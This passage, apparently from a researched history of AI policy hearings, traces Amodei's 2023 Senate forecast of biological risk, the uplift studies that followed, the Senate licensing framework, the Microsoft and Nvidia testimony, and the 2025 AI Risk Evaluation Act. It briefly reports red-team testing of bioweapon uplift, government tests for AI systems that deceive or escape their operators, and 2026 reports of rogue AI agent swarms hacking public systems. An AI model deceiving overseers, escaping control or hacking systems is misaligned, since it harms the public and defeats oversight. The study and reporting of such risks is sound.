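In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them to arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias, privacy violations and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks were two to three years away, when models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for "large-scale destruction", above all in biology. Long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own and might escape human control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

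Amodei asked the subcommittee to concentrate on the medium-term risks, which he said combined "imminence and severity". He took the long-term risks seriously, but thought they were too abstract to legislate about directly and that governments could prepare for them by dealing with nearer risks first.

Amodei based the dates on his view of how fast AI was improving. He estimated a system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these give growth of about six- to twentyfold a year. He concluded that Congress should write rules for the models of 2025 or 2026, because a law designed for those of 2023 would soon be out of date. The calculation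 measures what goes into training and cannot predict when a model will know enough biology to be dangerous, so Amodei relied on Anthropic's study for that prediction.

Amodei argued that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that this scarcity helps to prevent attacks. Anthropic and its outside experts had studied whether current models could supply the missing knowledge, and found that they could for some steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. His forecast concerned how many people would have the technical ability to attack, and did not cover how many would try or would also manage to get the materials and do the laboratory work.

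Amodei's forecast was firmer in his spoken testimony than in his written testimony, where it applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left that condition out of his opening remarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record. He later told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", a stronger claim than saying there was a substantial risk. He restored the condition near the end, when he told Hawley to aim for "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" and warned of "a really bad time" if nothing restrained what people could do with AI by then. Blumenthal had already said that the most severe biological dangers might be two years away or less.

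### What the senators could check

Amodei described the findings of the six-month study only at what he called "a very coarse level of detail". He did not name the biosecurity experts or explain what they had asked the models, how they had scored the answers, or how often the models had failed. He offered to brief any senator privately. He also wrote that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes, and that all of them had found the results "disquieting".

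The senators therefore had a conclusion and a second-hand account of how others had reacted to it. Nobody at the hearing suggested asking those officials what they had seen, calling one of the experts as a witness, or asking a government laboratory to repeat the tests. Blumenthal had at least talked to Amodei privately about how Anthropic tested its model. He kept the record open for two weeks for written questions, but the printed record contains none.

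Anthropic published a summary the next day, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The experts had spent more than 150 hours with a version of the model without the public product's safety filters. They found that models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level information. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied, but not all, and larger models were more capable. Anthropic also reported that changes in training and automatic filters meaningfully reduced the harmful answers.

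The summary contained information that would have been useful to the senators a day earlier. Anthropic thought that the help models could give an attacker was "likely small today", though growing fairly fast. It also still wanted to measure how much a model speeds someone up compared with a search engine. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of a model's dangerous advice an attacker could have found anyway. Amodei's statement that some of the knowledge was not on Google presumably rested on the experts' judgement.

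Some evidence was available for other scientists to read and criticise. Bengio and Russell both cited a paper on an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students questioned chatbots for an hour. According to Russell's written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), the chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and gave practical advice on obtaining them. The experiment supported Amodei's claim that existing models gave some dangerous help, but it could not support his predicted dates.

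Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, since a full list of what the model got right would help an attacker. But secrecy also made the study hard to criticize, and an honest mistake would have been as hard to find as a deliberate exaggeration. Amodei's testimony is the clearest case between 2023 and 2025 of a legislature relying on evidence that only a company held.

Outside checks are possible without publishing everything. In July 2024 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, began assessing how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with biological research tasks, as Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) described in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*. Anthropic later gave US and British government testing bodies access to its models before release. These arrangements were voluntary, but they gave officials something to compare with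 a company's own account, and the subcommittee had no such check in July 2023.

### Amodei's recommendations and the professors' alternatives

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models stored on companies' servers. He wanted strict cybersecurity standards for companies like his own, because a thief who copied a model would get its abilities without training it.

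Second, he wanted new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release, with outside experts and government specialists doing some of the testing. The tests would cover national security risks first, and could later cover bias, privacy or a model's ability to escape control. Four days earlier, Anthropic and six other companies had promised the White House that they would test their models. Amodei wanted Congress to make testing compulsory and require models to pass. He acknowledged that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary.

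His third recommendation was to fund the science of measurement, which he said was "in its infancy". Developers could not reliably find all of a model's bad behaviour before releasing it, and he told Blumenthal that without better methods the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". He proposed more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and for a planned public computing resource for AI researchers. The advice was sensible, but it also gave reason for caution about his own forecast, which rested on the same immature science.

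Amodei thought the three measures supported each other. Controlling the supply chain would keep the United States far enough ahead to impose strict rules on its own companies, and better measurement would make those rules effective. Unlike Altman, he did not ask for a new licensing agency. In his written statement he suggested NIST as the overseer, although NIST has no power to keep a product off the market. At the hearing he said he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created an agency or extended the powers of existing ones, as long as it acted quickly.

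Both professors wanted a new agency. Russell proposed licensing AI providers, registering their systems and requiring providers to prove that their systems were safe, as governments already require for aircraft and medicines. He noted that about 50,000 restaurants open in the United States every year even though each needs about ten permits. He also wanted regulators to pull a system from the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or helped terrorists build biological weapons, and to keep it off the market until the company showed that the failure would never recur. He expected the threat of bankruptcy to make companies spend their own money on understanding their systems, which he thought necessary because no government agency could match their resources.

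Bengio went furthest, calling in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) for licences for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, registration of models above a compute threshold, independent audits, and criminal penalties for developing or releasing systems with dangerous abilities. He also wanted an international treaty supported by a UN agency. Because he expected some people to break any rules, he proposed a network of secure laboratories in several countries to develop defences against rogue AI. He told Blumenthal that these laboratories should not be run for profit, so that defending humanity would be their only aim. He also said that no single country should control them, in case it stopped being a democracy.

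Bengio, one of the professors who testified, also made a claim that was hard to check. He said that by his calculations the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", and no senator asked to see the calculations.

The witnesses differed more on China than on testing. In his supply chain plan, Amodei assumed that the United States was in a race with adversaries and had to stay ahead. Russell, who had visited China's main AI institutions a month earlier, thought that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat and that most Chinese companies were building inferior copies of American systems. Bengio wanted first of all to agree on safety rules with China.

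The three witnesses largely agreed about openly released models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio's immediate advice was to stop releasing large ones. Amodei thought the risks from those already available were "relatively limited" but that the trend was very dangerous. He explained that a company running a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a user, but can do none of this once the model is on other people's computers. The technical point is correct, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sold access to a closed model, while Meta had just released its LLaMA models for download, so limits on open release would have hurt a competitor and had little effect on Anthropic. Bengio had no such interest and said he had been a "staunch advocate" of open source throughout his career, so his support for the same position is more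 persuasive than Amodei's.

### How Blumenthal and Hawley questioned Amodei

Blumenthal did not challenge the forecast. In his opening remarks he called the witnesses' written statements "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers. His first question was about the 2024 election, and his later questions about biology concerned remedies. He asked whether researchers could develop countermeasures in time, whether the law should require a way to shut a system down, and whether companies should have to report serious failures. The witnesses agreed with nearly everything he proposed, sometimes only by nodding, which Blumenthal noted for the record.

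He came closest to examining the study when he contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's use of graduate students for the same task. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei said he was "spiritually" in favour but did not want to criticise other companies. He thought it mattered more that regulators could change the tests as they learned, and he compared AI in 2023 to the first years of aviation, when people knew very little about why aeroplanes crashed. Blumenthal was already considering Anthropic's method as a model for legislation, though the subcommittee had not seen the results in detail. Nobody asked how Anthropic had derived its forecast of two or three years from the incomplete and unreliable help that AI gave in 2023.

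Hawley was much less friendly and asked about money, beginning with Google's stake in Anthropic, which newspapers had reported as $300 million and at least 10 per cent of the company. Amodei first said he did not remember the exact share and guessed "low double digits", then agreed that the reported figures sounded "broadly correct". He said Google did not control any board seats. The investment came with a commitment to spend money on Google's cloud computing, and he described the relationship as mainly about hardware.

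When Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine, Amodei said this was "not occurring at the present time" and that he could not speak about the future. Amodei described how Anthropic trained Claude on written principles, including one against producing misinformation. Hawley asked whether the company also told Claude "not to help massive companies make a profit". Hawley said that ethics was "in the eye of the beholder" and that what counted as ethical would depend on who controlled the technology.

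In May, Altman's financial interests had come up only through Kennedy's question about his pay. At the July hearing, Senator Josh Hawley got a large investor's stake on the record within a few minutes. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by his office, lists the role of Big Tech in smaller AI companies first among his questions. But Hawley never asked whether Anthropic or its investors stood to gain from the rules Amodei was recommending.

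Hawley also missed a chance to challenge Amodei on the spot. Amodei said, while describing Anthropic's approach to privacy, "We don't train on, you know, publicly available information." He must have misspoken, since chatbots like Claude learn from enormous quantities of public text. Hawley later asked whether AI companies should pay people for their data, but he did not return to the remark.

The two men were closer on national security. Hawley asked where chips came from and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said a very large fraction of chips passed through Taiwan at some stage. He thought moving factories to the United States would take five to seven years, longer than the timeline in his own forecast. When Hawley proposed restricting Chinese components, Amodei said he knew little about that and was more worried about where American products ended up.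 Anthropic pressed the same concern with the House in 2025.

### The first controlled studies

Within about six months of the hearing, two research teams ran the missing comparison with using the internet alone. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, had small teams play attackers and plan one of four biological attacks. For each scenario, one team used only the internet, and two others also used a chatbot, with a different chatbot for each team. Teams had up to seven weeks and 80 hours of work per person. Experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility.

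The plans made with a chatbot were "statistically indistinguishable" from the rest, and the experts considered none of them viable. The test was small, with twelve teams of three in the main comparison and three further teams with different backgrounds, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*. Each chatbot had only one team per scenario, so one gifted or careless team could change the result. The models dated from the summer of 2023.

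OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger. Its participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five tasks covering the stages from idea to release. The experts who marked the answers did not know who had used the model.

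GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only 100 participants the study could detect only very large effects. The biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students apparently used one with its normal safeguards, which may partly explain why they gained less. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". *Uplift* is the field's term for how much better people do with a model than without one.

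Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated its results. RAND had announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but its teams had only written plans. OpenAI's participants did no laboratory work either. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's private finding that the effect in 2023 was small. They could not refute Amodei's prediction, which was about models that did not exist yet.

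### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic reported in *Strategic warning for AI risk* that its newest model had helped novices somewhat in a small controlled study. Even the best plan written with the model's help contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Biodefence experts who separately tested the model reached mixed conclusions.

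Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and for the first time applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, including filters that check conversations in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons, a reason it restated in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It called the decision precautionary. Being unable to rule out such help is a weaker claim than having shown that the model could provide it, and much weaker than Amodei's claim about "all the missing pieces".

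Anthropic's controlled trials with Claude 4 models gave the clearest support for the forecast. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts gave the plans written with Claude much higher scores and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. Within a year, Claude had also gone from scoring below leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them, even though each virologist answered questions in their own speciality. The 2024 studies had found at most a slight advantage from using AI, so if the new result is right, the change came within the two to three years Amodei had forecast.

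Laboratory work is a harder test. In a 2024 pilot with eight people doing basic, harmless procedures, Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped. The people with only the internet did surprisingly well, which suggests that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many experts assumed. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to settle the question. In September 2025 Anthropic was sponsoring a larger laboratory study with an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics.

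RAND's published analysis has also moved closer to Amodei's view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments put too much weight on unwritten laboratory skill, which creates a false sense of security. They cited, among other cases, a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Because this evidence is historical and concerns a different kind of weapon, it does not invalidate RAND's 2024 experiment. But that experiment tested much weaker models, so it now offers little reassurance. By May 2026, the proceedings of a RAND workshop, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026), described AI misuse in biology as "a growing concern" for researchers and policymakers.

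Amodei was right that the danger would grow, and roughly right about when it would become serious enough to change how a company released its models. His strongest claim, that models would supply everything a non-expert lacked, goes beyond what these trials showed. Better plans and higher test scores make it more plausible, but participants in the planning trials did not have to make their plans work. The absence of a large AI-assisted attack would not count against his forecast, because it applied only if safeguards were missing, and companies, including his own, have since added them.

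Most of the evidence for Amodei's warning still comes from Anthropic. The company now publishes its study designs and general results, which is far more than the senators had in 2023. But it chooses what to release, and outsiders would need its permission and a version of Claude without safeguards to repeat the most important trials.

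## Microsoft, Nvidia and the Senate's licensing proposal, September 2023

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published the outline of an AI law, which began with a licensing system. Four days later they questioned Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depended on, about it under oath. Blumenthal called the outline a "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint", according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, but he and Hawley never turned the licensing system into a bill.

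### The five points of the framework

The text, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, first proposes an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and run programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would bind its staff, to guard against the regulatory capture that Marcus and Hawley had warned about in May.

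Altman had proposed a licensing agency at that hearing, but the senators' framework would have covered more products than his, with less strict requirements for each. He wanted licences only for future, more capable models, while the senators named one that OpenAI was already selling. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, but the framework required only that a company have a testing programme. The senators also included facial recognition, adopting part of IBM's argument for regulating high-risk uses.

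The second point, liability, came mainly from the senators. Hawley had pressed for a private right of action in May, when Altman would say only that clearer laws would be good. The framework would let the oversight body and private individuals sue a company if its models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm. Section 230 would not protect AI companies. Congress would also directly prohibit some harms, including non-consensual sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated child abuse material. The framework did not address how a claimant would prove that a model had caused the harm.

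The third point called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that grossly violate human rights. In July, Amodei had made securing the supply chain his first recommendation, but the policy predated this testimony. Blumenthal noted that the Biden administration had begun blocking sales of high-performance chips to China in October 2022.

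The transparency provisions would require developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, as Montgomery had requested on IBM's behalf. Companies would have to watermark or otherwise label deepfakes, and the new body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents.

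The last point was the protection of consumers and children. Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected and let them ask for a human review. The proposal would also give people control over how AI systems use their personal data and strictly limit generative AI involving children. Senators had raised this last subject more often than the companies had.

Blumenthal said at the September hearing that he could go down the framework and "tie the proposals to specific comments" by Altman and other witnesses. He did not do so, but sponsors rarely credit testimony so directly. People outside the companies had also asked for licensing. The executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had told the House Science Committee in June that the country might need a new organisation to license AI software, and Russell and Bengio had both asked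 for licensing in July.

### Microsoft's case for a licence

Seven senators took part in the hearing on 12 September, which lasted a little over two hours. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, supported the framework almost without reservation. In written testimony quoted in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called it "a strong and positive step". He told the senators that the most advanced models and the riskiest applications should need a government licence, as drivers do. He did not want a single agency to do everything, though. He said the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should still approve medicines and would need to learn how to assess AI.

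Smith also wanted "safety brakes" for any AI system that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid or the water supply. He compared them to a household circuit breaker, which cuts the current when something goes wrong. The framework used the same phrase for consumer rights such as notice and human review. Those rights could help someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but they would not stop a malfunctioning system from shutting down a power station.

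Jon Ossoff pointed out that Congress would have to define what it was regulating, and asked whether a licence would cover training a model, selling it or using it. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy, although a developer might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model would need one before anyone could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was "more the latter". He said a future "GPT-12" would need certification in the same way that Boeing has to get a new plane certified before United Airlines can fly it.

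This arrangement would have suited Microsoft. OpenAI would do most of the work of getting the licence, and Microsoft would build ordinary products on a model that the government had certified as safe. Smith also wanted the government to license cloud infrastructure providers, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). Microsoft was one of the few companies that could easily meet such a requirement, and a developer without its own data centres would have had to rent from a licensed provider. Even so, Microsoft had businesses in models, applications and data centres, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not have proposed obligations on all three.

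Hawley asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, from 13 and to verify users' ages, reminding him that the chatbot had urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Smith answered that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, that Microsoft had fixed the fault the next day, and that a 14-year-old could use such a tool to learn algebra. "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig," Hawley said. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith replied that he was not asking for trust and said, "That's why you have a licensing obligation," but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

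Microsoft could have raised the age without waiting for Congress. Smith made a reasonable argument about homework and offered to discuss the right age further, but his answer about licensing put off that decision.

### Nvidia's case against controlling chips and models

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, was much less enthusiastic about licensing. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors "could be subject to" stricter licensing "when necessary", but stressed that existing laws already covered many uses. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he said, because the algorithms were published and many models were open. He told Ossoff that the parameters of even a very large model would fit on a USB drive and that people could train one in a data centre anywhere. He therefore thought Congress could regulate how people used models but would find it hard to regulate who created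 them.

Dally's position matched Nvidia's interests at least as closely as Smith's matched Microsoft's. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone who trains models, so it gains from having many developers and loses if a licence discourages new ones. A rule about medical software or self-driving cars would do it little harm. Dally said that AI tools should be "widely available to everyone, not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms", which would also give Nvidia more potential customers.

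He also dismissed the risk that Altman, Amodei and the professors had treated as the most serious. "Uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality," he said. When Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true, Dally explained that a program cannot cause harm unless someone connects its output to something harmful, so companies should keep a person between the two when the stakes are high. That is good engineering advice, but it prevents harm only if companies follow it. By 2025 Google and IBM were advertising AI agents that act for their users with little or no oversight, as Leach (2026) points out in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*.

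The two companies disagreed about exports. Blumenthal compared AI to nuclear technology, where the United States restricts the sale of "chokepoint" equipment. Dally said that AI had no chokepoint, because companies in Asia and Europe also made chips and customers who could not buy from Nvidia would buy from them. Altman had told the same subcommittee in May that few competitive chips existed and that this gave the United States its leverage.

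Dally's argument about the longer term was better. He said chips are useful because of the software engineers write for them, so if foreign developers moved to another country's chips, they would write their software for those chips and the United States would lose its lead. This is a serious objection to broad export controls, and people repeated it in later disputes over sales to China. It also suggests that customers in 2023 could not leave Nvidia as easily as Dally had just implied, because so much software was written for its products.

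Smith replied that he did not want to look back and say that Microsoft had done something bad because somebody else would have done it anyway. He said that protecting people's rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". He had earlier told Hawley that China provided only 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, and Hawley had answered that the company could evidently afford to leave. Smith refused, arguing that General Motors' data in China was safer with an American cloud provider than with a Chinese one.

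His own plan for exports would have tied chips, cloud computing and models together. The government might allow Nvidia to sell to a country it had doubts about if the chips went to a trusted, licensed data centre whose operator checked who its customers were. The plan could work as a security measure, because a government can monitor a few data centres more easily than thousands of individual chips, but it would also have sent foreign buyers to companies like Microsoft.

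### Hartzog on half measures

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, was the only witness who did not represent a company. He said that AI policy had so far consisted largely of industry-led efforts to encourage transparency, reduce bias and adopt ethical principles. He called these "half measures", meaning steps that are necessary but not sufficient. He said they can create the illusion that lawmakers have done enough, and that they leave companies' business models and financial incentives unchanged.

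He argued that transparency does not produce accountability, because people can fully understand a harmful system and still have no means of stopping it. Removing bias from a surveillance tool may only make it work equally well against everyone, he said, and ethical principles are easy to adopt when no law makes a company give up money to follow them. He added that companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking exercises.

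Hartzog wanted the law to govern how companies design AI systems, using established ideas such as liability for defective products. He proposed duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that companies could not negotiate away. He also wanted to ban emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing and social scoring (rating people on their behaviour). He thought lawmakers who went straight to guardrails never asked whether a system should exist.

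He praised the framework for using many tools, but his criticism applies to much of it. The conditions for a licence were mostly procedures, such as risk management programmes and audits, of the kind he said companies could dilute. The liability provisions and direct prohibitions came closest to the full measures he called for, and were influenced least by company testimony.

Everyone at the hearing agreed with Hartzog, which made his argument easier to ignore. Smith said in his opening statement that Hartzog was right and that this was no time for half measures. Mazie Hirono said she wasn't sure what "half measures" meant for a technology that people could use for anything. Smith answered that they would have to define the term, but added, "I bet we can all agree that half measures are not good enough". No senator asked him whether Microsoft would accept the four bans.

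### Schumer's closed forums

The next day Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums" to educate senators quickly and build bipartisan support for legislation. Smith and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to attend, according to *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I* (Miller, 2023). The other guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and AI researchers. More than 60 senators came.

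Nobody took an oath, and the Senate published no transcript, though Schumer's office released written statements from the guests. Senators could submit written questions but could not question the executives directly. Schumer said afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. The show of hands revealed almost nothing about the companies' views, because people who wanted a licensing agency and people who wanted a research grant could both raise their hands.

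Hawley refused to attend and compared the forum to a cocktail party for big technology companies. At the hearing he thanked Smith for answering questions in public, saying "that's the way that this ought to be done". Elizabeth Warren, who did attend, objected that executives could talk to senators without facing hard questions. Civil society groups complained that the first guest list included too many heads of companies with money at stake. Blumenthal was more diplomatic, describing the forums as complementary to his own work and saying he hoped some of the guests would also testify to his subcommittee.

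Schumer defended the closed meeting by arguing that people speak more frankly without cameras and that committees would go on holding public hearings. He had a point about the cameras, since when Hawley invited Smith to "make a little news", Smith said his staff's one rule for him was not to make news without talking to them first. But Ossoff got a detailed answer about licensing in public, mainly because Blumenthal let him run past his five minutes. Public testimony can also be quoted later, as Warren and Trahan quoted Altman's, unlike a show of hands in a closed room.

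Although the hearings were open, Leach found that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". The study covered all six hearings that the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, published a roadmap based on the forums. Its most concrete recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to at least $32 billion a year. It left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees and did not include a licensing body, the most demanding proposal from the public hearings. Campaign groups responded with a "shadow report" that accused the senators of putting the industry's priorities ahead of the public's. The companies' written statements are public, but without a transcript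 of the discussion, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies talked the senators out of licensing.

### Licences and incumbents

The best-known objection to licensing is that it protects the leading companies, because they can most easily afford to comply. Altman and Marcus had both raised this objection in May. A regulator may also rely on those companies to learn about the technology, and come to treat their methods as the proper ones. Developers of open models would struggle to promise reliable incident reports, because they cannot monitor downloaded copies.

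Smith acknowledged to Ossoff that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain one. Dally wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models "without huge barriers".

Supporters of licensing reply that very few companies can afford to train the most capable models. A licence limited to those models would burden only those companies, as Altman had said he wanted. On this view, the objection is about where Congress sets the threshold.

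Smith described a case that this reply does not cover, in which an academic builds a small open model that does only four things well, but someone can use it to create a virus that spreads around the world. A threshold high enough to exempt academics would also exempt that model, and a rule that covered it would require many harmless researchers to get licences. Smith called this a "conundrum", and the only solution he offered was to build safeguards into the data centres where such models run. That would help only if the academic rented a data centre, and Ossoff was already worried about models on offline devices.

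The objection is strong against the framework as Blumenthal and Hawley wrote it, because they set no compute threshold, did not exempt small companies, and included facial recognition, which many smaller firms sell. Their conflict-of-interest rules would have made it harder for a company to win over the regulator's staff with the prospect of a job, but would not have made applications cheaper. The objection is much weaker if the framework has a high compute threshold, but the framework would then miss Smith's small, dangerous model.

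The framework failed for other reasons besides this objection. The sponsors never settled what a licence would cover, so they could not write a bill. John Kennedy, who in May had asked Altman to design the rules, said in September that the Senate was "not nearly ready" to craft a bill that looked "like somebody designed it on purpose". He expected small steps, and was promoting a bill that would only require companies to label AI content and say who owned the system. Schumer's forums then took up the autumn, when Blumenthal had hoped to finish his proposal, and President Biden's executive order that October covered some of the same ground without a vote. In January 2025 the Republicans took control of the Senate and Donald Trump, who opposed most of the framework's aims, returned to the White House.

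### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025 with a narrower bill. According to FedScoop, it came as Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over the code, the training data and the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

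Government testers would look for dangers such as a system that escapes its operators' control, deceives them, or could help an adversary build weapons. They would try to defeat its safeguards at least as skilfully as a sophisticated attacker, and give the developer a formal report.

The bill makes testing compulsory but sets no pass mark. A company could release a model that did badly, provided that it had taken part in the programme and supplied what the department asked for. This is much weaker than the licence proposed in 2023. Licensing remains only as an option for the Secretary of Energy to consider in a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days. The department would also have to develop options for dealing with *superintelligence* (in the bill, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control), including "potential nationalization". Congress would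 decide on rules after receiving the evidence, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The compute threshold answers most of the objection that such rules favor incumbents, because a start-up training a small model would not have to take part. Altman had told Ossoff in 2023 that a compute threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. The Secretary could propose a lower one, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

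The sponsors also left out of the bill most of what the 2023 framework offered the public, including a private right of action, limits on chatbots for children and a public database of incidents. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) promised "real transparency", but this meant giving information to the Department of Energy, and much of the testing would be classified. Independent government testing would at least fix the weakness of Amodei's July 2023 testimony, its reliance on Anthropic's own study.

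The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems, and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly warned about their own products.

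The leaders were not persuaded. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November election. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Durbin had also noticed, in May 2023, how unusual it was for industry leaders to ask for regulation, but he took it as a sign of good faith.

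In mid-September there was no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's main AI bills, including Hawley's, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Separate negotiations between the parties covered a duty on companies to design safe products, with a role for the federal courts, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Those talks had also stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

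Hawley later returned to the idea of lawsuits against AI companies. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, he called for new AI regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

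## AI companies before committees of the UK Parliament, 2023–2025

British committees asked AI companies many of the same questions as the US Senate did in 2023, but spent far longer on copyright. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, held the fullest inquiry. Its Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, looked at how large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would develop over the next three years. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, according to its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

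### Which companies came and which only wrote

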